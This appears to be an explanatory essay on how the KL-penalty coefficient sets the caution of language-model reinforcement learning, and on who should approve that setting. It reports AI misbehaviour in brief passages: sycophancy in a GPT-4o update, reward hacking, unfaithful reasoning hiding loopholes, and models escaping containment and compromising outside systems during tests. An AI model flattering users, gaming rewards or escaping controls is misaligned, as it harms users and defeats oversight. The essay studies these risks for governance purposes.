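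Some researchers would drop the deduction for uncertainty. Ni and colleagues, whose two-option experiment showed the harm a heavy penalty can do, extended their approach to simulated robots in work first released in December 2025. Their program learns 100 models of how the robot's surroundings might behave, all from the same fixed data, then trains one policy to do well on average across them. The policy bases its choices on everything that has happened so far in an attempt, so it can adjust as it goes.

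To test pessimism, they added a penalty for disagreement among the 100 models and varied its weight. Higher scores are better.

| Penalty weight | Movement, first benchmark (12 tasks) | Movement, second benchmark (9 tasks) | Robot hand (3 tasks) | Maze (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
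| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The heaviest penalty lowered the average in every group, and in the mazes even the lightest one lowered it sharply. However, the team had tuned the other settings with no penalty and kept them for every row, which favors the row without a penalty. The effect also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On one dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

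Pessimistic methods still do better in many cases. The best one averaged 83.6 on the first movement benchmark and 73.3 on the second, ahead of the averaging method on both. Averaging did best with poor or moderately broad data, where it was among the top methods on 10 of 18 datasets, compared with 3 of 15 when the data was better but narrow.

The same experiments show that a setting that looks safer can make performance worse. The program simulates what would follow from each choice, and stops when its models' predictions differ too much. When the team made it stop much sooner, the score on the first benchmark fell from 80.1 to 22.5. With shorter simulations, the program relied more on its own estimates of future rewards, which were far too high.

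Averaging needs chances to adjust, which a chatbot often lacks, and it also needs many models. The score on the first benchmark dropped to 65.9 with 5 models instead of 100, and Sahoo and colleagues had only three reward models.

### Recognizing each error

A team that saves copies of the model during training can look for the following signs. Each has at least one innocent explanation to rule out.

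| Sign | Likely error | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while human ratings fall | Too little caution | The raters misjudge unfamiliar answers |
| The reward rises, but a second reward model trained on the same data finds no improvement | Too little caution | The second reward model is less accurate |
| Answers grow longer while their ratings stay flat | Too little caution | The prompts have become harder |
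| Human ratings are still rising when training stops | Too much caution | The computing budget ran out |
| Correct but unusual answers stay rare, although the reward model scores them highly | Too much caution | The updates are too small or too few |
| The reasoning leaves out a loophole that the code uses | A penalty on the wrong text | The reasoning was unfaithful before this training |
| A tenfold change in β barely changes the measured KL | A penalty that isn't working | Training stopped before the penalty mattered |

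Any investigation should check for the last sign first. If the penalty isn't working, perhaps because of how the program estimates KL, then comparing values of β can't show anything about caution.

The most direct test is to train again with β at half and at twice the chosen value, changing nothing else. The team should repeat each run with a different random seed and have people compare the answers without knowing which setting produced them. If a smaller β gives better answers, the chosen value was too cautious, and if a larger β does, it wasn't cautious enough.

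Small differences take many judgments to detect. By the common standard of two standard errors, a team needs about 800 judgments of each model to distinguish one that people prefer to the reference model 60 percent of the time from one they prefer 55 percent of the time. If the settings are still too close to tell apart, the 2022 curve supports choosing the more cautious one, because the loss from going too far grows faster than the loss from stopping short.

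## Deciding who approves the level

Two people can agree on every test result and still want different levels of caution. Take the earlier example in which the reference model flatters users in 20 percent of its answers. The reward model may wrongly favor flattery, or it may rightly favor honesty. After training, the share of flattering answers would be:

| | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model wrongly favors flattery | 40% | 22% |
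| Reward model rightly favors honesty | 8% | 18% |

Suppose the engineers put the chance that the reward model is wrong at 25 percent. Someone who counts every flattering answer equally will choose β = 1, which gives an average of 16 percent, against 19 percent at β = 10. Someone else may think that making the model worse than it was is m times as bad as missing an improvement of the same size. If q is the chance that the reward model is wrong, that person should choose β = 1 only when

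q × m × 18 < (1 − q) × 10

β = 1 is better when q is below about 36 percent if m = 1, or below about 16 percent if m = 3. If q is 25 percent, the two people therefore choose differently, and further testing of the model can't settle what m should be.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one. The classic statement is Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

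Rudner thought people often make this decision without noticing. He pointed out that the usual significance levels in statistics, such as 5 percent and 1 percent, are only conventions. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question. Similarly, a developer who leaves β at a software library's default of zero may not have consciously chosen that value.

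In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same finding may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so there is no single standard of proof for a scientist to apply. Rudner had anticipated something like this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 25 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 25 percent, and so has still made a value judgment. His argument isn't very convincing, because a person can be 25 percent confident of something without first accepting a claim about their own confidence.

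In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. The distinction also matters in a company, where an engineer's private doubt about a reward model may be vague, but the summary for senior staff needs a figure or a word such as "low". The engineer has to decide whether to round up or down.

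In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's point to choices that scientists make during research. For example, in studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify borderline slides of rat livers. If they counted a doubtful slide as cancer, they risked a false alarm, and if they didn't, they risked missing a real danger. They made these choices before anyone calculated a probability. People who label a chatbot's answers as flattering or merely friendly face the same problem, and so do engineers who decide whether a collapsed training run counts as evidence or as bad luck.

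Setting β is an action, so for a training run it doesn't matter whether scientists, strictly speaking, ever accept hypotheses. The run can't start without a number, leaving the setting blank gives the library's default, and waiting for more evidence has its own drawbacks. Jeffrey's reply still supports a division of labor, in which engineers provide the table above and their estimate of 25 percent, and someone else supplies m. But Douglas's point also still applies, because the engineers had to make value judgments to produce the table. Whoever approves the level needs to know about the judgments that could change the result.

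### Who pays for each mistake

| Who | Too little caution | Too much caution |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Flattering, false or harmful answers | Needless refusals and improvements that never arrive |
| People who don't use the product | Harm from what users or AI agents do | Benefits they would have had from a better model |
| The developer | A withdrawal, lost trust, repair work | Slower progress, extra computing, lost sales |
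| Staff | Pressure to explain a failure | Pressure to explain a delay |

The harm to users can be serious. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the flattering GPT-4o update, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Outsiders can be harmed too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models got past controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face. This was a containment failure and provides little evidence about reward penalties, but Hugging Face had no part in deciding how careful those tests should be.

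Caution also has real drawbacks. After that incident, OpenAI added monitoring that takes about 20 percent more computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The developer sees that cost on a bill, but users who would have benefited from a better model usually never find out what they missed. They don't complain, so an approver who listens only to complaints will hear too little about excessive caution.

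### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update that made the chatbot flatter users describes how the company weighed conflicting evidence and got it wrong. Besides the new reward from users' clicks, the update included fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of each user. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself.

A small example shows how the weight on a click reward can act as a caution setting. Suppose the total reward is

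main reward + w × click reward

An honest answer gets 0.7 from the main reward and 0.5 from clicks, while a flattering answer gets 0.4 and 0.9. The flattering answer has the higher total only when the weight on clicks, w, is above 0.75. The company published neither its actual weights nor a KL coefficient, β, and its explanation concerns the balance of rewards. A larger β might have limited the damage, but nothing in the account suggests that a change in β caused it.

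Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behavior generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, and nobody had explicitly asked them to check for flattery. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

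The company had to decide whether the testers' unease justified holding back an update that had done well on the measurements. It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

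The user tests deserved less weight than they got. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the things its A/B tests measure, and training had just rewarded the model for earning those clicks. A model that had learned to please users instead of giving them good advice would tend to do well in the test for the same reason it did well in training. The expert testers were few and their judgments were vague, but they hadn't supplied the reward, so their errors were less likely to match the reward's errors. Anyone who approves a caution level should look for at least one measure that wasn't a source of the training reward.

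OpenAI then changed what could stop a launch. The safety tests that could block one had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while the company had used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. Under the new rules, someone must explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch, and problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block it. OpenAI also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It planned a test phase for volunteers, better tests of flattery, and fuller public notes on each update.

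In Rudner's terms, OpenAI lowered the amount of evidence needed to stop a launch because it now took the harm more seriously. It will probably delay some good updates because of a tester's hunch, which seems reasonable when an update reaches so many people at once. But these rules apply at the end of the process and don't require anyone senior to approve a new reward signal, or its weight, before training starts. The account also doesn't name the person or group who made the final decision in April, so an outsider can't tell whether the new rules changed who decides.

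### Safety cases before training

More recent guidelines from the company move the review earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development. People can disagree about what "acceptably" and "enough" mean, just as they can about m in the flattery example, so a safety case still needs someone to decide what is acceptable.

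On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI behavior is difficult to predict at each new level of ability.

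*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist Bu Shuqing (卜), describes the review. The training team first writes the safety case, which covers training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can also read the case, and auditors must get enough access to check it.

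The review continues after training starts. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time, and the company should have a plan ready to pause every related run if a new problem might invalidate the safety case. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) adds in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that the leaders responsible for a run should answer in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. OpenAI had just paused training of its latest models after reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

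Neither Bu nor Ifeng lists a KL coefficient or any other training coefficient among the requirements. The closest items in Bu's account are adjusting the graders that score answers and repairing training tasks that a model could exploit. Both reduce errors in the reward, whereas β limits how far training follows the errors that remain. A training team could apparently meet every requirement without telling the reviewers what β was or how far the policy was likely to move. Adding the caution level to the safety case would be easy, and the dissenting report is a natural place to argue for a different level.

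A veto works much like taking the lowest score from several reward models, since one doubtful reviewer is enough to stop the run. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a serious flaw 40 percent of the time and wrongly block 10 percent of sound runs. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the flaw only about 6 percent of the time, but together they would block about 27 percent of sound runs. However, reviewers, like reward models, can share errors. They read the same document, work for the same company and want the same product to succeed, so the chance that all three miss a flaw is probably well above 6 percent. The dissenting report is valuable mainly because it gives them something to read that the training team didn't write.

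### Approval rules at other companies

Most published approval rules start from dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of three companies. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are inadequate, and said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. The companies differ in who approves the decision. The table includes rules from Google DeepMind and Anthropic as they stood in 2025, and an earlier rule that OpenAI described in a safety update.

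| Company | What triggers a review | Who reviews or approves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, earlier rule | A report on a model's abilities before deployment | An advisory group recommends, company leaders decide, the board oversees |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Starting or continuing a frontier training run | Senior reviewers, each with a veto |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model reaching an alert threshold | Internal councils approve the response plan |
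| Anthropic, 2025 | High-risk cases | The matter goes up to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's board. None of these rules assigns β to anyone. They would catch a badly chosen value only if it led to a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard, and a model that flatters people may have neither problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, focuses on a limited set of abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for laws in California and the European Union, applies its risk process to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use, so it mostly applies after someone has chosen the training settings.

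The earlier OpenAI rule and the newer one also treat disagreement differently. When an advisory group only recommends, leaders can go ahead despite its doubts. With individual vetoes, the head of safety can stop a run that everyone else wants. The veto adds caution if the head of safety feels free to use it, which is hard to judge from a written rule.

### Engineers, leaders, regulators or the public

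The engineers who run the training have the best technical understanding of the level. They know whether the penalty works at all, and they can respond within hours when the policy starts to drift. But knowing how to measure flattery gives them no special authority on how much of it the public should tolerate. They may also be judged on rewards and release dates, which a stricter level would hurt. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company's employees decided how to supervise an unreleased model and how quickly to resume training after models had coordinated to escape their confinement. However, a senior approver who doesn't understand the code may insist on doubling β in a program where the penalty does nothing. The engineers therefore need a say in any arrangement, but their expertise doesn't cover m.

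Company leaders can stop a training run, pay for more tests and take responsibility for the result, but they gain from an early launch while other people bear much of the harm. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blames a culture of sprinting from launch to launch, which he thinks new rules alone wouldn't fix. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Leaders also want to avoid a public failure, as the quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows, but that motive works best for harms that appear within days and are clearly traceable to the product. For slower harms, the leaders need someone above them. Not For Private Gain argues that at OpenAI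 this is the nonprofit, which still controls safety and security decisions under commitments to state attorneys general.

Regulators can represent people outside the company and hold competitors to the same rule, so that a cautious developer doesn't lose business to a careless one. OpenAI itself wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, according to Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. But a legal minimum for β would be nearly useless, because a developer could meet a minimum of 0.05 and then put the penalty where its average effect is zero, or multiply all the rewards by ten. Regulators could instead require a named person to approve the level on written evidence, or limit outcomes such as the share of harmful answers, though their legal powers vary by jurisdiction. Either way, someone inside the company would still have to choose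 β.

That leaves the people affected by the model, who have a strong claim to decide how to trade one kind of harm against another because the harm falls on them. OpenAI did follow users' feedback in April 2025, and it led the company wrong. OpenAI first said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). But a click shows only whether someone liked one answer at that moment. A developer could instead show a panel of people the table at the start of this section and ask how much worse they think added flattery is than a missed improvement. If they typically answered "three times as bad", the engineers' estimate of 25 percent would point to β = 10.

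In a panel's average, people who enjoy a little flattery may outweigh the few whom it could seriously hurt, such as someone with an eating disorder. A separate limit on answers to vulnerable users would protect them better than changing the average. A panel also can't meet every time a setting changes, and people who never use the chatbot may be hard to recruit even though it affects them.

On balance, company leaders are the best choice for final approval, since they can see the internal evidence and stop the run. Their judgment about harm should draw on what affected people say, and another team should argue the opposing case. Regulators can make sure the approval step isn't skipped. This arrangement is still weak when the leaders badly want to launch. Giving final approval to any of the other three wouldn't fully solve that, because they all depend on the company for information or cooperation.

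### Approving a range

Leaders can't approve every adjustment. Some software changes β after each measurement, and a problem may need an answer in the middle of the night. A practical middle course is for leaders to approve a range and for engineers to work inside it. An approval for an imaginary run might look like this:

| Item | Approved range |
|---|---|
| β | 0.03 to 0.1 |
| Distance from the original model, on a fixed set of prompts | At most 15 nats |
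| Weight on users' clicks | At most 0.3 |
| Flattering answers, as judged by independent raters | No more than in the current model |
| Helpfulness, as judged by the same raters | At least as high as in the current model |

The range needs more than β and a limit on distance, because the same β can have different effects and a policy can become much more flattering while moving only a short distance. The last row guards against excessive caution. A very strong penalty would satisfy every other limit but leave the model almost unchanged, so leaders may want to ask for a definite improvement.

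The range should be narrow enough that leaders would accept any value in it. In the flattery example, a range for β from 1 to 10 would be far too wide, because the share of flattering answers could be anywhere from 8 to 40 percent, and the engineers would be making the judgment that the leaders were supposed to make. Between β = 5 and β = 10, the share is 22 to 23 percent if the reward model is wrong and 17 to 18 percent if it is right, so leaders can safely let the engineers choose any value from 5 to 10.

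Engineers would need further approval to leave the range. They would also need it to add a reward signal or change the reference model, even if every number stays within its limits. The GPT-4o update shows why a new signal should require approval. Each of the update's changes looked good separately, so a rule that reviewed only large individual changes might have let all of them through.

Given a range, engineers may keep choosing the least cautious end, where the training reward is usually higher. This does no harm in a single run if the leaders really would accept that end. But if each new model becomes the starting point for the next, five runs could each stay within 15 nats and together move much further than anyone approved. Measuring each run's distance from the same fixed model prevents this, and the leaders have to decide again when that distance approaches the limit.

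## What developers have published about their settings

Most published values of β come from developers whose models anyone can download. They usually give the number and sometimes a reason. None of the passages used for the table below names the person or group who chose the setting, and only one comes with a measurement of how much training changed the model.

To train models on human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT, and Touvron and colleagues (2023) at Meta used 0.01 for the two smaller Llama 2 chat models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. DeepSeek used 0.04 for mathematics in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced GRPO. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) still cites 0.04 as a typical value for tasks with checkable answers.

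The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, has published values for several models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) gives coefficients for three sizes of OLMo 2. The institute's next report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes training without a KL penalty. The Chinese company Xiaomi had already dropped the penalty, as described in *MiMo* (2025). For 2026, the table adds GLM-5 and Kimi K3, based on Lambert's account, and a 400-billion-parameter model described in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026).

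A dash means that the passage describing the setting omits the item, though it may still appear elsewhere in the document or in released code. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Model and date | β | Estimator | Reference model | Measured KL | Reason given | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 (history) | 0.02 | K1 in the reward | Model trained on sample answers | – | Limits overoptimization of the reward model | – |
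| Llama 2, 2023 (history) | 0.01 for 7B and 13B, 0.005 for 34B and 70B | – | Model before reinforcement learning | – | Stability, less reward hacking | – |
| DeepSeekMath, 2024 (history) | 0.04 | K3 in the loss | Model trained on sample answers | – | – | – |
| OLMo 2 7B, November 2024 (history) | 0.05 (0.07 in another passage) | – | – | Curve over the run | Chosen from four values | – |
| OLMo 2 13B, November 2024 (history) | 0.1, then 0.03, then 0.1 | – | – | – | Chosen from four values | – |
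| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 0.001 | K3 in the loss | Latest policy, replaced every 400 steps | – | Room to explore, stability | – |
| OLMo 2 32B, March 2025 | 0.1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| MiMo, May 2025 | No penalty | – | – | – | Better results, no loss of stability | – |
| Olmo 3, December 2025 | No penalty | – | – | – | Freer updates, no overoptimization or instability | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Varies by subject, no value | Corrected K3 in the loss | – | – | Subjects benefit from different strengths | – |
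| Trinity Large, February 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| GLM-5, 2026 | No penalty | – | – | – | Faster improvement | – |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | No penalty | – | None | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Readers cannot use the β column to rank these models by caution, because the effect of a given β depends on the reward scale and the code. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reports that, in experiments on small models, adding a penalty with β = 1 and also dividing the rewards by their standard deviation did about as much harm as doing neither. The division probably enlarged the rewards, which offset the penalty.

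### The reasons developers give

Seven of the fourteen rows include a reason, and in two more the developers report searching over several values. In the two oldest rows, the developers wanted a penalty partly because the reward model could be wrong. OpenAI also tested how much a larger penalty would reduce another problem, the loss of ability on some public language tests. Raising β to 2, a hundred times the default, didn't prevent the loss.

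From 2025 on, the reasons developers give mostly concern stability, test results and speed. Among the later rows, only *Olmo 3* mentions overoptimization, to explain why the team could do without a penalty. The reason DeepSeek gives for R1-Zero explains why it kept replacing the reference model, but not why it set β to 0.001.

In giving their reasons, none of the developers compares the harm from too little caution with the improvements lost to too much. A developer may have done so privately, but readers can't check that comparison or find out who made it. Walsh and colleagues come closer than most to identifying people. They list 42 authors, mark the core contributors and link to a fuller statement of who did what, but where they discuss choosing β, they don't say who chose it. This omission is minor for a small research model but matters more for a model that a company releases to hundreds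 of millions of people.

### How the OLMo 2 team searched

OLMo 2's reinforcement learning used mathematics problems with checkable answers and instructions whose constraints a program could verify. For the 7B and 13B models, the team tried β values of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1. It used one random seed while searching for a good configuration, then up to four after choosing the settings. Because the search used only one seed per value, the best-performing value may have come out ahead by chance.

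For the 7B model, the paper marks 0.07 as the final value in a list in the text but gives 0.05 in its table of settings. If a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one, the best policy multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.6 million at 0.07 and 485 million at 0.05. Both values constrain the best policy only slightly, so the mistake probably has little practical effect. Anyone repeating the run would still need the released code to find out which value to use.

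The 13B model went through three stages because, after the first, it scored lower on two mathematics tests than an earlier development version had. The team then trained it on problems from one of the tests with β = 0.03, and from the other with β = 0.1. At each stage, the team repeated the search over β, starting from the best model so far. The description does not specify whether the reference model changed too. If it did, the three penalties together allowed more movement than any one of them would alone.

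The 32B model shows what a search based on average scores could miss. The description of its training gives β = 0.1 and mentions no search. Its scores before and after reinforcement learning were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.7 | 87.6 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 46.8 | 49.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| Safety | 91.9 | 85.9 |
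| Average of all ten tests | 68.8 | 68.8 |

The average didn't change because gains elsewhere offset a six-point fall in safety. Someone who cared mainly about the average would have seen no reason to adjust β, while someone who gave safety extra weight might have tried a larger one. There is no matching run with a larger β, so it's unclear whether one would have worked. The scores do show that a model trained with a checkable reward can get worse at things the reward doesn't measure, such as refusing harmful requests, even if the program checks every mathematics answer correctly.

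### Why developers are dropping the penalty

The Allen Institute used a penalty of β = 0.1 in March 2025 and none in December. *Olmo 3* describes removing the penalty as common practice and argues that doing so lets the policy change more freely and "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training". *MiMo* makes nearly the same argument. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* simply omits the penalty, "following recent practice".

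The best argument for dropping the penalty is still Lambert's, that checkable rewards are hard to exploit. The number of developers who have dropped it is weaker evidence than it seems, because they cite each other, and following an earlier result doesn't test it independently. For example, *Olmo 3* and *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* both justify omitting the penalty by citing the same 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues.

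The argument from checkable rewards also applies to only part of Olmo 3's training. About 21,000 of the roughly 105,000 prompts (20 percent) used for reinforcement learning on its reasoning models were general chat. Another language model, Qwen3 32B, scored the answers to these prompts from 0 to 1. It compared some answers with a reference answer and judged the quality of open-ended ones without one. A policy can learn to exploit a judge like this much as it exploits a reward model. Yet the team mainly used mathematics to test changes to the training algorithm, because full experiments were slow and expensive.

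The finished 7B reasoning model shows no obvious damage. During reinforcement learning, its score on the chat test AlpacaEval rose from 50.6 to 52.1, and its safety score rose from 67.7 to 70.7. This is mildly reassuring, but AlpacaEval also uses an AI judge, which may share some of the training judge's preferences. Human ratings or a second run with a penalty would be better evidence.

The length of training matters more without a KL penalty. The team first trained the 32B reasoning model for 750 steps and later continued to 2,300, stopping because it ran out of computing power while scores were still rising. It also raised the upper clipping limit to allow larger updates. Training length and clipping, two of the remaining restraints on the policy, were therefore looser than they might have been, and the team set neither with reward errors in mind.

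Removing the penalty can also make training fail. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL penalty collapsed when rewards were rare and came only at the end of an attempt, and its errors increased as training went on. The paper therefore used β = 0.04 for its main GRPO comparison. The models learned from scratch and had no earlier model to stay close to, so the penalty measured distance from the copy of the policy that had written the latest answers. The result supports limiting how far the policy moves while it reuses old answers, but it is little evidence about whether a chatbot should stay close to its original model. In a separate test with a language model on school mathematics, the paper used a penalty of 0.001.

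DeepSeek takes a more careful position in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, where the penalty varies by subject and mathematics may need none. This fits the model's training, in which one stage of reinforcement learning combined reasoning, tasks using software tools and general conversation. Rules supplied the reward for the first two, while a reward model judged the general tasks using a separate scoring guide for each prompt. A penalty that varies with the reliability of the reward makes more sense than a single value of zero for everything.

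But DeepSeek gives no values where it introduces β and explains this choice. It also gives no value for its drift threshold δ, which it applies only to answers with below-average rewards. The same report does give precise values for other training settings, such as the number of steps, the learning rates and the amount of text for a new component that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. The older *DeepSeek-R1* is more informative about the caution level, because it gives a coefficient and a schedule for replacing the reference model.

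The report on Trinity Large is similarly uneven. Sirovatka and colleagues describe a short stage of reinforcement learning in one paragraph. They preferred checkable rewards and used a learned reward model where there was no clear right answer. A KL penalty is most justified in that second case, but the paragraph doesn't mention a penalty, an estimator or a reference model. Sirovatka and colleagues call the model a preliminary release and explain that they used most of their cluster time for earlier training.

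They are much more open about a different penalty, which discourages extreme values in the model's raw outputs during that earlier training. They had planned a weight of 0.0001, but a bug in the code set it to zero. When they later tried to add the penalty partway through, larger weights destabilized the model, and they settled on 0.000001. If they had published only the planned weight, it would have described a penalty that never applied, and a published β could be wrong in the same way.

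### What the system cards contain

Companies that keep their models' weights private often publish a system card, a long document about a model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The section on the training process mostly covers where the data came from. One sentence covers the training that follows the initial learning from text, and it gives only the aim, an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Anthropic's published constitution for its models. The section doesn't give a KL coefficient, a deduction for uncertain rewards or a training radius.

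In the card's summary, "safety margin" refers to classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests once the model is in use, and not to rewards. Anthropic chose a wider margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks, and it warns that the classifiers will also block some harmless requests. It gives no number for the margin.

The card also has a section on reward hacking and lying during reinforcement learning. Such results can be more useful than a coefficient for judging whether a model behaves well, but they can't show how much restraint the training applied or whether a different amount would have worked better.

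Anthropic announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found "no meaningful differences" between the card's training summary and earlier ones. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the earlier Mythos 5, lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic hadn't disclosed.

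In a post on cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes reducing reward hacking another way, by fixing or removing training tasks that encourage bad behavior. It warns that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models improve. The company also plans to publish regularly on its models' behavior and alignment, beyond what its system cards contain.

This evidence is about Anthropic and does not cover the latest system cards from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gave no KL coefficient either, but a company can use a KL penalty without publishing the coefficient. Anthropic's description of its training process is consistent with a strong KL penalty, a weak one or a different safeguard.

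## Writing a disclosure that outsiders can use

A company that leaves the KL coefficient out of its system card may still have to explain its training to a regulator. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which currently sets out this duty, requires developers to give the documents on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training data.

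### Whether EU law reaches β

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces the Act's list of what the documents must contain. The list includes the "key design choices", with the reasons and assumptions behind them, the goal the developer built the model to optimize, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable".

There is a good argument that this covers β, because β is part of the formula that a run with a KL penalty maximizes, and nobody can say exactly what the run optimizes for without giving it. But the annex doesn't mention KL penalties, and it leaves the developer to decide which choices are "key". "Parameters" could also mean the model's internal numbers, as it usually does in machine learning. A developer who wrote only "we limited how far the model moved from an earlier version" could plausibly claim to have complied. Developers of the most capable models,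 which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also describe alignment and fine-tuning in detail, which makes leaving out β harder to defend. The Commission could settle the question by amending the annex, which Article 53 lets it do as technology changes.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for this documentation. The form recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 on how and why the developer made the key choices. Its sample answer describes a model that learns from human preferences "for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data). This stopping rule is one caution setting, but the sample omits the KL coefficient, β. Companies will probably copy the sample's level of detail, so adding a clause about the KL penalty would be an easy way to get β into the documents.

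The AI Office and national authorities can ask for both answers, but businesses that build products on the model don't receive them. Developers who sign the Code keep every version of the documents until ten years after the model's release. Article 53 exempts developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source license, unless the model has systemic risk. This exemption does less harm than it could because most published values of β come from developers who release their weights.

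### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, it can request documents, access models to evaluate them and require corrective measures. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* explains that the AI Office may run its own evaluation when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request source code, model weights and as much access as the company's own employees have. Source code could show that a penalty was switched off or placed where it had no average effect. The regulation's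 examples of access don't include training logs, which would contain the measured KL, so the Commission might have to request those separately.

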